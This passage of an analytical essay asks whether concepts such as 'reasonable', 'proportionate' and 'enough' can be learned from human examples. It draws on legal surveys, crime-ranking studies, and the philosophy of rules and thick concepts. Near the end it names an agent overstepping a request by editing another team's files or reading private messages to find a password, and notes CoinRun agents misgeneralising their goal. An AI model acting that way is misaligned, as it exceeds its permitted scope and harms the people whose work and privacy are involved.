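A learner that knew what people in each country thought was average and ideal could guess that the reasonable amount was somewhere in between, but not where. The Spanish figure for books is one-seventh of the way from the average to the ideal, while the German figure for trial delays is seven-eighths. The researchers picked their examples to show how much countries can differ, and most of the medians come from groups of around 70 people, so the exact fractions don't mean much. But the hybrid account doesn't specify what the fraction should be either.

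Tobia describes three ways people might combine the ideal and the average. They could start from the ideal and relax it because few people live up to it, start from the average and raise it when common behaviour is bad, or treat both as evidence in every case. All three fit the data, and Tobia doesn't choose between them. If the weights on the ideal and the average vary freely between questions and countries, the reasonable amount may be no more natural a concept than the weighted sum of a gear's speed and temperature.

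The ingredients are also facts about people. A learner that had never studied people would not know how many loud events a football field usually holds, or how many the neighbours would like. It might work out part of an ideal on its own, such as how many calories a body needs. But if the hybrid account is right, it could reach the human idea of a reasonable amount only by studying people.

### How hard is it to fall in between?

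Tobia's 2018 paper sets the chance rate at one third, because a number unrelated to the average or the ideal would be equally likely to fall below both, between them, or above both. All the countries except India scored well above that rate. But the main count in the ten-country study includes ties, so it treats the American answers about landlords as falling between the average and the ideal, even though the medians for the average, the ideal and the reasonable amount were all 24 hours.

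Tobia and colleagues also report a stricter count, in which ties don't count as successes. The success rate stays above half in eight countries but falls to 48.5 per cent in Lithuania and to zero in India. Lithuania had a perfect score on the first count, but its stricter score of 16 questions out of 33 gives the hybrid account only modest support, since chance would give about 11.

The reasonable amount can fall between the average and the ideal even when people have misunderstood the question. One question asked about unexpected extra costs on a $10,000 building contract. The Lithuanian translation gave the unit as tens of thousands of dollars, which probably led people to think of building projects in general. Their median for a reasonable extra cost was $20,000, twice the price of the original contract, but it still lay between their figures for the average ($22,500) and the ideal ($10,000).

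The Indian results are hard to interpret. India was the only country where the median answer for the ideal percentage of school students who are bullied was higher than the median for the average percentage. On eight more questions, including those on tax cheating, exercise and building delays, India was the only country that differed from the rest in how the average compared with the ideal. Hardly anyone can believe that more bullying would be ideal, so a problem with the translation or with participants' attention seems likelier than a different idea of what is reasonable. Careless answers could explain a rate of 30 per cent, though they should also have put a few medians strictly between the average and the ideal. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence, because Hindi was the only language in the study from outside Europe.

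Even a perfect score on the strict count might not show that anyone has a hybrid concept. Tobia considers the possibility that people think only about ideals, disagree about them, and settle on something in the middle. If so, the reasonable amount should be above the mean ideal about as often as below it. But for 19 of the first 20 questions, it was on the same side of the mean ideal as the average was, which is good evidence against this explanation.

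Individuals may also disagree about what "reasonable" means, which is harder to rule out because each participant gave only one kind of answer. Suppose half of the people took it to mean average and the other half took it to mean ideal. Their mean for television would be halfway between 4.00 and 2.34 hours, or 3.17, close to the 3.19 in Tobia's experiment. Medians have the same problem, since a mixed group's median can't fall outside the range of its subgroups' medians. Ten countries with a similar mix of opinions would therefore appear to share one concept. Researchers could check this by asking the same people for the average, ideal and reasonable amounts, or by looking for two clusters in the individual answers.

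The pattern also extends beyond the word "reasonable." Tobia took the first 20 questions from psychologists who had found that the "normal" amount, too, tends to fall between the average and the ideal. Tobia and colleagues explain that some of the same psychologists later found that when people are asked to think of a number of hours of television, without being told what kind of number, the first that comes to mind reflects both what is likely and what is good. This could mean that the blend is a basic part of human thought and therefore widely shared. But it would then be better evidence of how human minds come up with numbers than of a structure in the world that other learners would also find.

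### Is "reasonable" an English idea?

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues in *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006) that the modern sense of "reasonable" is a product of English-speaking culture. She traces it to the British Enlightenment and thinks other European languages have no exact equivalent, even when they have a similar-looking word. On this view, German *vernünftig* and Spanish *razonable* express somewhat different ideas from "reasonable", and using them to translate it hides the difference.

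The legal history that Tobia and colleagues review gives Wierzbicka some support. One scholar they quote says reasonableness was once "almost unknown" to most legal systems in continental Europe. Many of those systems instead used the "good father of the family", a model of careful conduct from Roman law. In 2014 France replaced this phrase in its laws with a word for "reasonable", and according to a note on the amendment in the National Assembly, the two notions were identical. So lawyers had a similar standard without the English word, which counts against a strong version of her claim.

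The same history makes agreement between the ten countries less impressive, because these societies didn't arrive at their standards independently. Many of them inherited ideas from Roman and French law, and lawyers have since spread the language of reasonableness through international agreements. A United Nations convention on the sale of goods, which 97 states have ratified, uses that language in 40 of its 101 articles.

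The ten-country results don't refute Wierzbicka, because people place the "normal" amount, like the "reasonable" one, between the usual and the best. If the translators had chosen words closer to "normal", "sensible" or "acceptable", the pattern would probably have been much the same. The results suggest that several languages have some word for an amount in that range, but the words could differ in everything else they imply.

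Work by the psychologist Igor Grossmann and colleagues (2020) is more direct evidence against her. They found that people think of rationality as abstract and aimed at getting as much as possible of what you prefer, and of reasonableness as also considering the particular situation and moral concerns. According to Tobia and colleagues, the distinction appears in books in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Russian, and Grossmann's team also ran a survey in the United States and Pakistan. If the contrast is this widespread, English speakers didn't invent it. The contrast also implies that a learner could be excellent at getting what it wants without needing the idea of being reasonable, unless it had to deal with people.

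Baumgartner and Kneer (2023), in *The meaning of 'reasonable'*, challenge the hybrid account with evidence from English alone. They collected Reddit comments that joined two adjectives with "and". People usually join adjectives of similar tone, as in "cruel and manipulative", so the adjective paired with a word is a clue to whether people use that word to praise or criticise. Baumgartner and Kneer trained a program on three kinds of words. Some, like "generous", are evaluative, meaning that praise or criticism is part of their meaning. Others, like "wooden", only describe. Words like "sunny" also describe, but people tend to associate them with something good or bad. The program classified 91 per cent of its test comments correctly. It then labelled 53 per cent of the uses of "reasonable" as evaluative, 30 per cent as like "sunny", and 17 per cent as descriptive.

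Baumgartner and Kneer assume that a hybrid concept would behave like "sunny", whose positive tone disappears in some contexts. They therefore conclude that "reasonable" is mainly about what is good. But a word can express praise while custom helps decide when it applies. Calling a plumber's price reasonable is a compliment, even if we judge the price by what other plumbers charge.

Some of the program's other labels are also odd. It put 79 per cent of the uses of "unreasonable" in the same class as "sunny", although it classed most uses of "reasonable" as evaluative, and it treated "prudent" as a descriptive word like "loud" or "short". The method may be better at detecting a word's tone than at separating the parts of its meaning.

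### Custom or cost?

Neither the average nor the ideal says anything explicit about cost, yet an influential theory in American law defines reasonable care entirely by cost. Under the Hand formula, someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. The rule closely resembles the one for optimal stopping, because it tells people to keep adding precautions as long as each saves more than it costs. Once someone had put a value on the losses, any learner that understood the risks could apply it without knowing what people usually do.

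Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, tested whether ordinary people apply it. In the first experiment, 99 Americans acted as jurors in four invented cases. In one, a man was burned in a collision that would not have hurt him if a transport company had bought trucks with reinforced sides. Jaeger told participants that the stronger trucks would have saved society an expected $50,000 and cost either $25,000 or $75,000 more than those the company bought. Participants also learned that either 10 or 90 per cent of others in the company's position would have bought the stronger trucks.

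Custom made a large difference. Participants found the defendant negligent 77 per cent of the time when most others would have taken the precaution, and 49 per cent of the time when few would have. Whether the precaution was worth its cost had no significant effect. In case the gap between costs and savings had been too small to notice, Jaeger ran a second experiment with 111 people in which they differed by a factor of nine. The result was the same. Across both experiments, participants found negligence in 66.5 per cent of cases when the precaution was worth its cost and in 63.3 per cent when it wasn't.

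The instructions may have encouraged this. Jaeger used real jury instructions, which define negligence as a lack of "ordinary care". Tobia and colleagues note that a supporter of the cost theory could object that this wording favours custom. But real jury instructions rarely mention the Hand formula, so jurors would hear something similar.

Participants clearly did not judge by custom alone. In the first experiment, 42 per cent found the defendant negligent even when few others would have taken the precaution and it cost more than it saved. Only 19 of the 99 participants followed custom in all four of their verdicts, and 5 followed cost in all four.

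Two further experiments varied the share of people who would have avoided the accident from 0 to 90 per cent. Findings of negligence rose fairly steadily with that share, with no clear jump at the halfway point. Individual participants used the information differently, depending partly on the kind of case. When companies had decided against a precaution, 10 of 60 participants began to find negligence once a small minority would have taken it, and 5 did so only at half or more. When the defendants were individuals, most of whom had failed to notice, remember or react to something, 4 of 53 participants followed the first pattern and 18 the second. Most participants fitted neither pattern. So even if people everywhere take custom into account, they may use it differently from case to case.

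Before running the experiments, Jaeger tried the first set of cases on a small class of Vanderbilt University students taking degrees in both law and economics. Almost all of them judged the cases purely by cost and benefit. The trial was informal, and the students had chosen a subject in which the Hand formula is famous, so they may have recognised the cases as exercises in applying it. The result still suggests that training can replace the ordinary standard with another.

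Legal training in general doesn't seem to have this effect, since the unusual group had studied economics as well as law. The Polish legal experts gave in-between answers nearly as often as other Poles did. Tobia and colleagues describe a survey of more than 600 American law professors in which 84 per cent said that custom should generally help decide what is reasonable and 70 per cent said the same of what is good or fair, but only 40 per cent said it of efficiency.

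The students and the other participants read the same facts about the trucks, the burns and the prices. They disagreed about which facts should determine the limit, not just about where to set it. A learner could therefore understand everything about an accident and still not know what a jury would call reasonable, because that also depends on what kind of people are on the jury.

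## Do people agree on what response is proportionate?

To judge whether a punishment is proportionate, people need to rank offences by seriousness and decide how much punishment each one deserves. The ranking doesn't determine the amounts. If a burglar gets one year in prison and a murderer gets twenty, an armed robber could get two, ten or nineteen and still come between them. Two juries could therefore agree on the ranking and both convict him, but want very different sentences.

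Researchers have found that people agree much more about how to rank crimes than about how severely to punish them. But critics dispute how much the agreement about ranking means, because the researchers chose which crimes people ranked.

### Ranking twenty-four crimes

The best-known study of how people rank crimes is *Concordance & Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007), by the law professor Paul Robinson and the psychologist Robert Kurzban. They wrote 24 short descriptions of thefts, frauds, assaults and killings, and asked people to order them by how much punishment the offender deserved. In one of the mildest, a man takes two pies home from an all-you-can-eat buffet, and in one of the worst, a man tortures and kills a child he has kidnapped for ransom.

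Kendall's W measures how similar a group's rankings are, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) gives a W of 0.95 for the study, about the same as when people compare the brightness of groups of spots. Readers of travel magazines ranking eight destinations typically reach 0.52, and economists ranking their field's top 20 journals reached only 0.095. The economists had a harder task, because their journals were all good, whereas it's easy to agree that killing a child is worse than taking a pie.

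*Putting Desert in Its Place* (Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein, 2013) cites a W of 0.88 for the same study and repeats part of it with 530 people and 12 of the crimes. Among the 264 people who read the original descriptions, W was 0.836. These participants also compared the crimes in pairs, and disagreed more when two crimes were close in seriousness. For example, 75 per cent thought stealing a microwave deserved more punishment than stealing a drill, and 25 per cent thought the opposite.

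The other 266 people read about the same crimes, but six of the descriptions contained an extra fact. When the drill thief had already served time for a similar theft, the share who wanted to punish him more than the microwave thief rose from 25 to 81 per cent. Without the extra fact, most people thought a head-butt at a football game was worse than a slap in a shop, but most thought the reverse when told that the man at the game had completed a course in anger management. The majority's ranking reversed in three of the six pairs, although it hardly changed in the two pairs that involved only killings. People in this group still agreed with one another almost as much as the first group did, with a W of 0.816.

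So people seem to agree on the ordering and on some of the factors behind it. Robinson thinks people rank offenders by blame alone. But an earlier conviction and a completed course are also evidence about what someone will do next, and Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein argue that people consider that too.

### Did the researchers choose the agreement?

In *Some Realism about Punishment Naturalism (with Responses)*, Braman, Kahan and colleagues (2010) argue that people disagree deeply about which acts are wrong and how wrong they are. One of their examples is a man who can get to his best friend's wedding only by stealing a bus ticket from a wealthy passenger. Americans might think the theft is wrong, while Indians might think his duty to his friend comes first.

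Robinson, Jones and Kurzban (2010) reply in *Realism, Punishment, and Reform* that both groups in the wedding example could agree that stealing is wrong and needs a justification, but disagree about whether a wedding is a good enough one, so the example isn't really about theft. They admit that they built their 24 crimes only from principles that nearly everyone accepts, such as that injuring people is worse than damaging property and that doing harm on purpose is worse than doing it carelessly. In one story, the offender steals a clock radio from a car. They would expect less agreement if he stole the ashes of the owner's father instead, because people disagree about how much ashes are worth.

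They had also expected people to disagree about whether taking the pies should be a crime at all. People did, but there was still near consensus about where it ranked. Agreement broke down outside what Robinson and Kurzban call the core of wrongdoing. In a second set of cases, 22 per cent of participants would have imposed no criminal liability for using marijuana, and 42 per cent none for bestiality.

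In *A Core of Agreement* (2010), Braman, Kahan and Hoffman reply that this method leaves out the disputes that matter in practice. Americans disagree about whether a battered woman who kills her sleeping husband is a murderer, and whether sharing a digital song with a friend is theft. So people who rank murder and theft in the same order can still disagree about what should happen to the woman.

Robinson and colleagues challenge their critics to get the same level of agreement from the disputed cases. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks researchers can create agreement at will, since nobody could get a W of 0.95 from cases where people have no shared views. But Robinson and colleagues also define the core as whatever people highly agree about, so agreement within the core can't show how large the core is. We could get a similar result by asking people to rank plants by how tree-like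 they are after removing every plant that might be a shrub.

### Guessing the laws of Eshnunna

Old laws partly avoid this problem, because their writers weren't trying to get modern readers to agree. The psychologist Daniel Sznycer and the legal scholar Carlton Patrick used offences from the Laws of Eshnunna, a Mesopotamian code about 3,800 years old, and from China's Tang Code, about 1,400 years old. According to the University of Central Florida's *New Study Offers Clues to Origin of Laws*, they also used modern offences from Pennsylvania, and the participants came from the United States and India.

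Participants saw each offence without its legal punishment. Some rated how serious it was, and others acted as lawmakers and chose a fine or a prison term. Sznycer and Patrick excluded anyone who had attended law school (*Human Intuitions about Justice across Cultures and Millennia*). They report that participants' ratings of seriousness correlated positively with the punishments in both ancient codes (*Hammurabi in the genome*). For example, participants and the Tang lawmakers both thought it worse to beat someone to death in a fight than to bet goods on games of chance.

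There were large exceptions. Under the Tang Code, a master who killed an innocent slave got one year of penal servitude, and could pay a fine instead. Participants considered this offence very serious. They and the lawmakers may have agreed that killing a person is very bad but disagreed about whether a slave's life counted as much as anyone else's.

The researchers influenced the results somewhat by choosing which codes to include. They excluded codes that mixed punishments with no common measure, such as exile and burning, because they couldn't have ranked those punishments. This kind of correlation also tests only whether punishments rise with people's judgments of seriousness, so it would have been the same if the Tang lawmakers had made every penalty ten times as long.

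*Laws about bodily damage originate from shared intuitions about the value of body parts* applies a similar method to injuries. Five legal codes, ancient and modern, rank the value of body parts in broadly the same order as 614 people in the United States and India. This ranking may be the best candidate for one that a learner could find without studying anyone's opinions about punishment. Someone who knew what people use their eyes and toes for could work out that losing an eye is worse than losing a toe.

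### How much does each crime deserve?

Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein also asked their 530 participants to choose a punishment for each crime from 30 options, which ran from no liability to the death penalty. The participants had agreed about the order of the crimes, but they disagreed widely about the punishments. For a robbery with a beating, about 95 per cent of answers fell between no punishment and 13 years in prison. For the death of a baby in a car, the equivalent range was from two weeks to the death penalty. Some spread is inevitable with 30 options, but the number of options doesn't account for ranges this wide.

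Part of the explanation may be that some people are harsher in general. *Disagreements about Justice (2013)* points out that a harsh person and a lenient one can give very different sentences while ranking every offender in the same order. Jones and colleagues think the differences would mostly disappear once a society had chosen its maximum punishment, whether death, life in prison or fifteen years. People would then have to fit many different cases, in order, into a limited number of punishments.

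This works only if people also agree about the spacing. With a maximum of fifteen years, three crimes ranked in the same order could get one, two and fifteen years or five, ten and fifteen. People who read the original descriptions agreed more about the two ends of the scale than about the middle. About two-thirds chose the same sentence for the worst crime and half chose the same one for taking the pies, but only 18 per cent chose the most common sentence for the robbery with a beating.

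Societies also differ on which punishment is suitable. *Criminal Victimization in Global Perspective* (Van Dijk, Van Kesteren and Smit, 2007) reports an international survey that asked people how to sentence a 21-year-old man convicted of burglary for the second time, who had stolen a colour television. They could choose prison, a fine, community service, a suspended sentence or anything else they thought suitable. In 2004 and 2005, 13 per cent chose prison in France and in Austria, compared with 47 per cent in the United States, more than half in Mexico and Japan, and 76 per cent in Johannesburg.

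These gaps don't seem to be due to chance. In Australia, for instance, the figure stayed between 34 and 37 per cent in the surveys of 1989, 1992 and 2000. In *Public Attitudes and Sentencing Policies Across the World*, Van Kesteren (2009) found that differences between individuals explain very little of the variation between countries.

Some of the variation may still come from circumstances. The same stolen television is a greater loss to a poor household than to a rich one, and for someone with almost no money, a fine may be harder to bear than a few weeks in prison. A learner that knew about incomes could allow for both, but it probably couldn't predict from incomes alone that the French and the Japanese would disagree so much about the same burglar.

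### The proportionality test in court

Judges also use the idea of proportionality to decide whether a government has gone too far in restricting people's rights. Under the test that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court developed, a restriction with a legitimate aim must meet three conditions:

- **Suitability:** the restriction helps to achieve the aim.
- **Necessity:** no other measure would achieve the aim equally well with less of a burden on people's rights.
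- **Balance:** the benefit is great enough to justify the burden that remains.

In 1980 the court considered a German ban on sweets that contained chocolate but were mostly puffed rice. The government wanted to stop shoppers mistaking them for real chocolate. The ban was suitable, since nobody can buy a product by mistake if it isn't on sale. But the court held that it wasn't necessary, because a label would protect shoppers just as well and let the manufacturers stay in business. So the judges could strike down the ban without deciding how much a shopper's mistake matters compared with a manufacturer's freedom to trade.

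They would have needed to decide that to choose between two kinds of label. Suppose the choices had these effects each year, in invented figures:

| Measure | Mistaken purchases prevented | Cost to manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 10,000 | €500,000 |
| Large label | 10,000 | €20,000 |
| Small print | 7,000 | €5,000 |

Anyone who wants fewer mistakes and lower costs should prefer the large label to the ban, however much they care about each. The large label also passes the necessity test, because the small print is cheaper but less effective. Whether it passes the balancing test depends on a value judgment that the table doesn't settle. The large label prevents 3,000 more mistakes than the small print and costs €15,000 more, so the extra protection is justified only if preventing one mistake is worth more than €5.

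The necessity test is seldom this clear-cut. If the large label prevented only 9,900 mistakes, the ban would be slightly more effective, and a strict judge would have to let it proceed to the balancing stage. Judges also have to decide which burdens count, just as designers who penalize side effects have to decide which side effects count.

### Discovery or borrowing?

Courts in much of the world now use some version of the German proportionality test. Most of them borrowed it, at least in part, so its spread is weaker evidence that it is a natural way to think about limits than if each had arrived at it separately. The test grew out of nineteenth-century Prussian law, under which judges could overturn police measures that went further than necessary. It spread through the European courts and to countries such as Israel and South Africa. When South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished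 the death penalty in 1995, its judges discussed German, Canadian and European law at length.

Canada is a less certain case. Its Supreme Court set out a very similar test in 1986 without crediting German law, but its judges could have met the idea in European human rights cases. American courts never adopted the whole German test, but they often ask whether the government could have used a less restrictive means, especially in free speech and religion cases. This makes independent discovery more plausible for necessity than for the full test, though American and European lawyers have shared ideas for centuries.

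There's also a reason to expect different learners to arrive at the idea of necessity independently. Any agent with a purpose and limited resources does better by avoiding losses that achieve nothing. Applying the same reasoning to other people's losses is a further step, and the agent might have no reason of its own to take it.

### Where an outsider would go wrong

A learner could understand crimes and their consequences very well and still disagree with people about which crimes deserve more punishment. Suppose two men each shoot at someone, intending to kill. One kills his target, and the other misses because his target bends down to tie his shoe. They are equally dangerous, so a learner that thought punishment was only for preventing future harm would treat them alike. Robinson and colleagues report that people in many cultures want to punish the murderer more, even though the difference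 is luck. They add that law professors regularly argue against this view in class and persuade only a minority of their students.

Jones and colleagues think natural selection may have given people these shared intuitions, because such intuitions helped our ancestors live in groups. If so, other social animals that faced the same kinds of problems might develop similar ones, but a learner that had never needed protection from its neighbours might not. The 2010 reply concedes that the evidence doesn't yet show whether the intuitions have a special source or come from ordinary social learning.

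People seem to learn at least part of the scale from the society around them. After Finland formally introduced community service as a sentence, the share of Finns who chose it for the burglar rose markedly from its 1989 level. In the United States, people who wanted to send him to prison recommended an average of 37 months in 1989 and 28 months in 2004. A learner that knew everything about burglary but had only the 1989 answers would have recommended a sentence nine months longer than the 2004 average.

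## Do examples of human judgment fix where the limit lies?

Examples of human judgment can mislead a learner even when nobody changes their mind. Any finite set of judgments fits many rules, and those rules can give different answers in the next case. Philosophers call this underdetermination. It affects every concept, and some philosophers think evaluative concepts have a further problem.

### Green and grue

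Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in the 1950s. In it, every emerald examined so far is green, and a thing is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2031, or blue and not examined before 2031. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". But the grue rule predicts that emeralds first examined in 2031 will be blue.

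Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words you start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" isn't enough reason to reject it. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2031 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if examined before 2031 and bleen otherwise.

Goodman thought we should prefer "green" because people have used it in many past predictions, which makes the choice depend partly on our history. The natural abstraction hypothesis implies that the structure of the world favours "green", so a learner without that history would choose it too.

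### Plus and quus

In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke raised a related problem about what people mean. In his example, someone who has done many sums, but only with numbers below 57, is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All their past answers fit this rule as well as ordinary addition, but under this rule the correct answer to 68 + 57 is 5.

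They might reply that they learned to add by counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. Their dispositions don't settle the matter either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes. We can check the emeralds in 2031, but in Kripke's case even a complete record of the person's past doesn't seem to show which rule they were following. Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about the individual settles this, and that we call an answer correct when it agrees with the community's. Roderick Long reads Wittgenstein as making the milder claim that people can grasp a rule even though no rule contains its own applications in advance.

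Dodd (2023), in *Rails Invisibly Laid to Infinity*, describes two extreme views of what makes an application of a rule correct. One is that our reaction to each case determines what the rule requires. The other is that reality makes one way of continuing the rule the simplest or most natural. On the first view, a learner has to predict our reactions to find where "enough" lies in a new case, while on the second it might find the limit without studying people. Dodd rejects both views, and also rejects a well-known attempt at a middle position because it is still too close to the first.

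### A day's work or a hundred changes

A hypothetical software team lets its programmers do small jobs without approval. In the team's records, every job that went ahead without approval took at most a day and involved at most 100 changes. Every job that needed approval exceeded both figures. A learner could conclude that the limit is a day's work or that it is 100 changes.

The team then gives its jobs to an agent that makes 10,000 changes an hour. The agent reaches 100 changes in 36 seconds and could make 80,000 in an eight-hour day, so two rules that always agreed when people did the work now set limits that differ by a factor of 800.

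Other rules fit the records too. Perhaps the team cares about how much a colleague can check in an afternoon. If that is about 100 changes, this rule currently gives the agent the same limit as the rule about changes. But the two rules will give different limits as soon as the colleague gets an agent to help with the checking and can check more changes. The records therefore don't determine what the limit depends on or where it lies.

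More records of the same kind wouldn't help. By Bayes' rule, the odds between rules A and B after seeing the cases are

P(A | cases) / P(B | cases) = P(A) / P(B) × P(cases | A) / P(cases | B)

If both rules predict every past verdict equally well, the last fraction is 1, and the odds don't change even after a million cases. The theorems on natural latents don't help either, since they assume both learners already make the same predictions.

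A preference for simple rules makes contrived alternatives unlikely. Suppose the learner halves a rule's starting probability for every extra bit needed to state it. "At most 100 changes before 2031 and at most 3 afterwards" might take 20 bits more than "at most 100 changes", which would make it about a million times less likely. But "a day's work" and "100 changes" are both short. If the learner's vocabulary made "100 changes" 3 bits shorter, the learner would favour it by 8 to 1 for a reason unrelated to the team.

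A case where the rules disagree is much more useful. Suppose a programmer once used a script to rename a variable in 3,000 places in ten minutes, without approval, and nobody minded. If that reaction has a 90 per cent chance under the day's-work rule and a 5 per cent chance under the other, the odds become 18 to 8 in favour of a day's work. A second, independent case like it would raise them to about 40 to 1. Even then, the team might not accept 80,000 changes from the agent, because a renaming is easier to check than most changes.

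### Could an outsider learn what counts as cruel?

John McDowell argued in 1981 that evaluative concepts can be hard to learn for another reason. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* (2014) quotes an example from Margaret Little. It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who is easily hurt, or to forget a person when sending out party invitations, but a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap isn't being cruel. It is hard to say what the cruel acts have in common without using the idea of cruelty.

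The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out McDowell's argument that cruelty can't be separated into a descriptive pattern and an attitude of disapproval. If it could, an outsider who couldn't even imagine the concern behind the word could learn the pattern and apply the word correctly to new cases, and he thinks no such outsider could. Philosophers call an evaluative concept "shapeless" if the things it applies to share no pattern that we can describe in non-evaluative terms.

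Overstepping a request looks similar. An agent might overstep by rewriting a module, editing another team's file, or reading a colleague's private messages to find a password. These actions have little in common in how many files or characters they change, and reading the messages changes nothing.

The weak point is the claim that an outsider would fail. If it means only that the word's meaning doesn't include a descriptive pattern, a learner could still discover one, just as chemists discovered that water is H2O long after people began using the word "water". To rule this out, McDowell's supporters need the stronger claim that no such pattern exists. Väyrynen found no direct argument for that claim in the literature. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen had seen anyone defend was that, for all we know, the claim is true.

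Roberts argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011) that anyone who thinks description and evaluation are inseparable in concepts like cruelty must accept shapelessness. Simon Kirchin holds that view but, according to a review of his *Thick Evaluation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds McDowell's argument from shapelessness inconclusive and defends inseparability on other grounds.

Väyrynen adds that non-evaluative concepts raise the same difficulty. We would struggle to say what painful things have in common without using the idea of pain, and "horse" and "red" are notoriously hard to define. People still learn all three words. If Väyrynen is right, the lack of a definition for "enough" is no reason to think it is harder to learn than "horse".

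### Learning from finitely many examples

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that there must be a pattern in how our moral verdicts depend on the facts. They begin with someone who breaks a promise, which we judge to be wrong. We change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life. When we then learn that many more people died as a result, we judge it wrong again.

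People have finite minds and see finitely many examples, yet they can apply a word like "wrong" to cases they have never met. As Tsu (2012) explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that people pick up a pattern the cases share. The pattern may be very complicated, and it may be a list of alternatives, as when some games involve competition and others involve skill or luck. Without such a pattern, they argue, it would be incredible that people apply the word so consistently.

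Tsu replies that people could learn the word in other ways. They might learn typical examples and compare new cases with those, which would explain why they recognise a robin as a bird faster than a penguin. They might learn defaults with exceptions, such as that birds fly. Or a shared way of responding to the cases might unite them. In Tsu's example, an elderly Chinese person dances in colourful costumes for their aged parents, which Chinese people would recognise as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances and notice what they have in common without understanding why they count as piety.

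Tsu also objects that a pattern too complicated for anyone to state may be too complicated to learn. It is fair to ask how such a pattern could be learned, but people recognise faces and grammatical sentences without being able to say how they do it.

These replies weaken the claim that all the cases share a feature, but a learner doesn't need a shared feature. It can learn typical examples and defaults, which are also regularities, but it needs a way to measure similarity. Tsu points out that the two minerals we call jade, jadeite and nephrite, are similar by one measure and different by another. The agent's 80,000 changes raise the same problem, because the job is like earlier jobs if we measure hours and nothing like them if we count changes.

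### What each side still owes

Later arguments are more about skill than about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes a 2006 argument by Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who allow that a reason can depend on context. For example, the fact that a remark is funny is usually a reason to make it, but perhaps not if the remark is also offensive. They argue that someone can judge new cases reliably only if there are finitely many such reasons, and finitely many things that can cancel or strengthen them in regular ways.

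Mark Schroeder replied in 2009 that we often gain knowledge in other areas without relying on principles, and that McKeever and Ridge overestimate people's wisdom. Uri Leibowitz suggested in 2014 that moral skill can cover a wide range of cases and still fail in completely new ones. Leibowitz's view seems to fit judgments of scope best. Experienced programmers may agree about nearly every job a person could do in a day but have no reliable opinion about an agent that does 800 days' work in one day.

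Those who believe in a descriptive pattern still have to produce one that works for a concept like cruelty, or explain how people learn a pattern they can't state. A program that predicted people's verdicts in new cases, as language models often can, would be evidence that there is something to learn. But a program trained on human writing might rely on evaluative words, which the pattern was supposed to do without. McDowell's side has to argue that no descriptive pattern exists, not just that nobody has found one, and explain why people who share a concern so often agree about cases they have never discussed.

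### When does a concept extend in only one way?

Stuart Armstrong has studied what should happen to a concept when the features it was built on no longer occur together, a task he calls concept extrapolation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he gives examples with different outcomes. The concept of energy survived the move from Newton's physics to relativity, and only one later concept could really replace it. The everyday idea of temperature has two successors, the physicist's quantity and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. The ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no real successor in modern physics, although some of the predictions people made with them still hold.

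Armstrong thinks an extension is most likely to be unique when the everyday concept was a rough version of something simple underneath. That often happens in physics. The same could be true of the software team's limit of 100 changes, if it was always a rough measure of how long a colleague spends checking them. The team would then have a clear reason to base the agent's limit on checking time. If the team had adopted the limit out of habit, no underlying quantity would favour one extension over the others.

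When several rules fit the training examples, training can hide the need to choose between them. In a simple video game called CoinRun, agents learned to reach a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents ignored it and ran to the right. Armstrong's own work used pictures of one handwritten digit above another, in which both digits were always 0 or both were always 1. A program could learn to sort these by the top digit, the bottom digit or a single curve in either. Even unlabelled pictures of a 0 above a 1 show that the top and bottom digits can differ.

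In the same way, a learner could detect from a log of the agent's work that hours and changes are no longer correlated, even if the log contained no human verdicts. Without those verdicts, the learner could identify the question this raises but not answer it.

Daniel Filan raised a version of Goodman's problem when he interviewed Armstrong. Suppose someone has always wanted a higher bank balance. That fits both a permanent wish for a high balance and a wish that lasts only until the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record that keeps growing, reaches a certain length. Armstrong replied that human values don't generally reverse for no reason, and that people would say they don't want theirs to. This is a sensible reason to ignore the second possibility, but it depends on knowledge of people. A learner without that knowledge would have only simplicity to go on, and Armstrong doesn't want to rely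 too much on simplicity.

When several reasonable ways to extend the examples remain, Armstrong suggests being conservative and choosing something acceptable under all of them. This works better for limits than for many other values. If the limit could be either 100 changes or a day's work, an agent that stops after 100 changes stays within both. But it would also refuse to rename a variable in 3,000 places, which the team might have welcomed. The agent also has to exclude contrived rules first, since one of them will always forbid whatever it is about to do.

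Armstrong calls this kind of caution a placeholder. He thinks it is harder to get the right extension onto the list than to choose it from the list. A learner that considered only hours and changes could ask which one the team meant and still never find out about the colleague's afternoon.

### Would more data or simpler rules help?

If a limit follows no pattern, neither more data nor a preference for simple rules will help a learner find it. Suppose a manager approves or rejects jobs according to mood. More data would only lengthen the learner's list of past verdicts, and a preference for simple rules would lead it to a rule the manager doesn't follow. The limits that people share probably do follow a pattern, at least in familiar cases, since people who have never met rank many crimes in nearly the same order. Disputed cases, such as whether tidying a file is reasonable, could be closer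 to the manager's verdicts.

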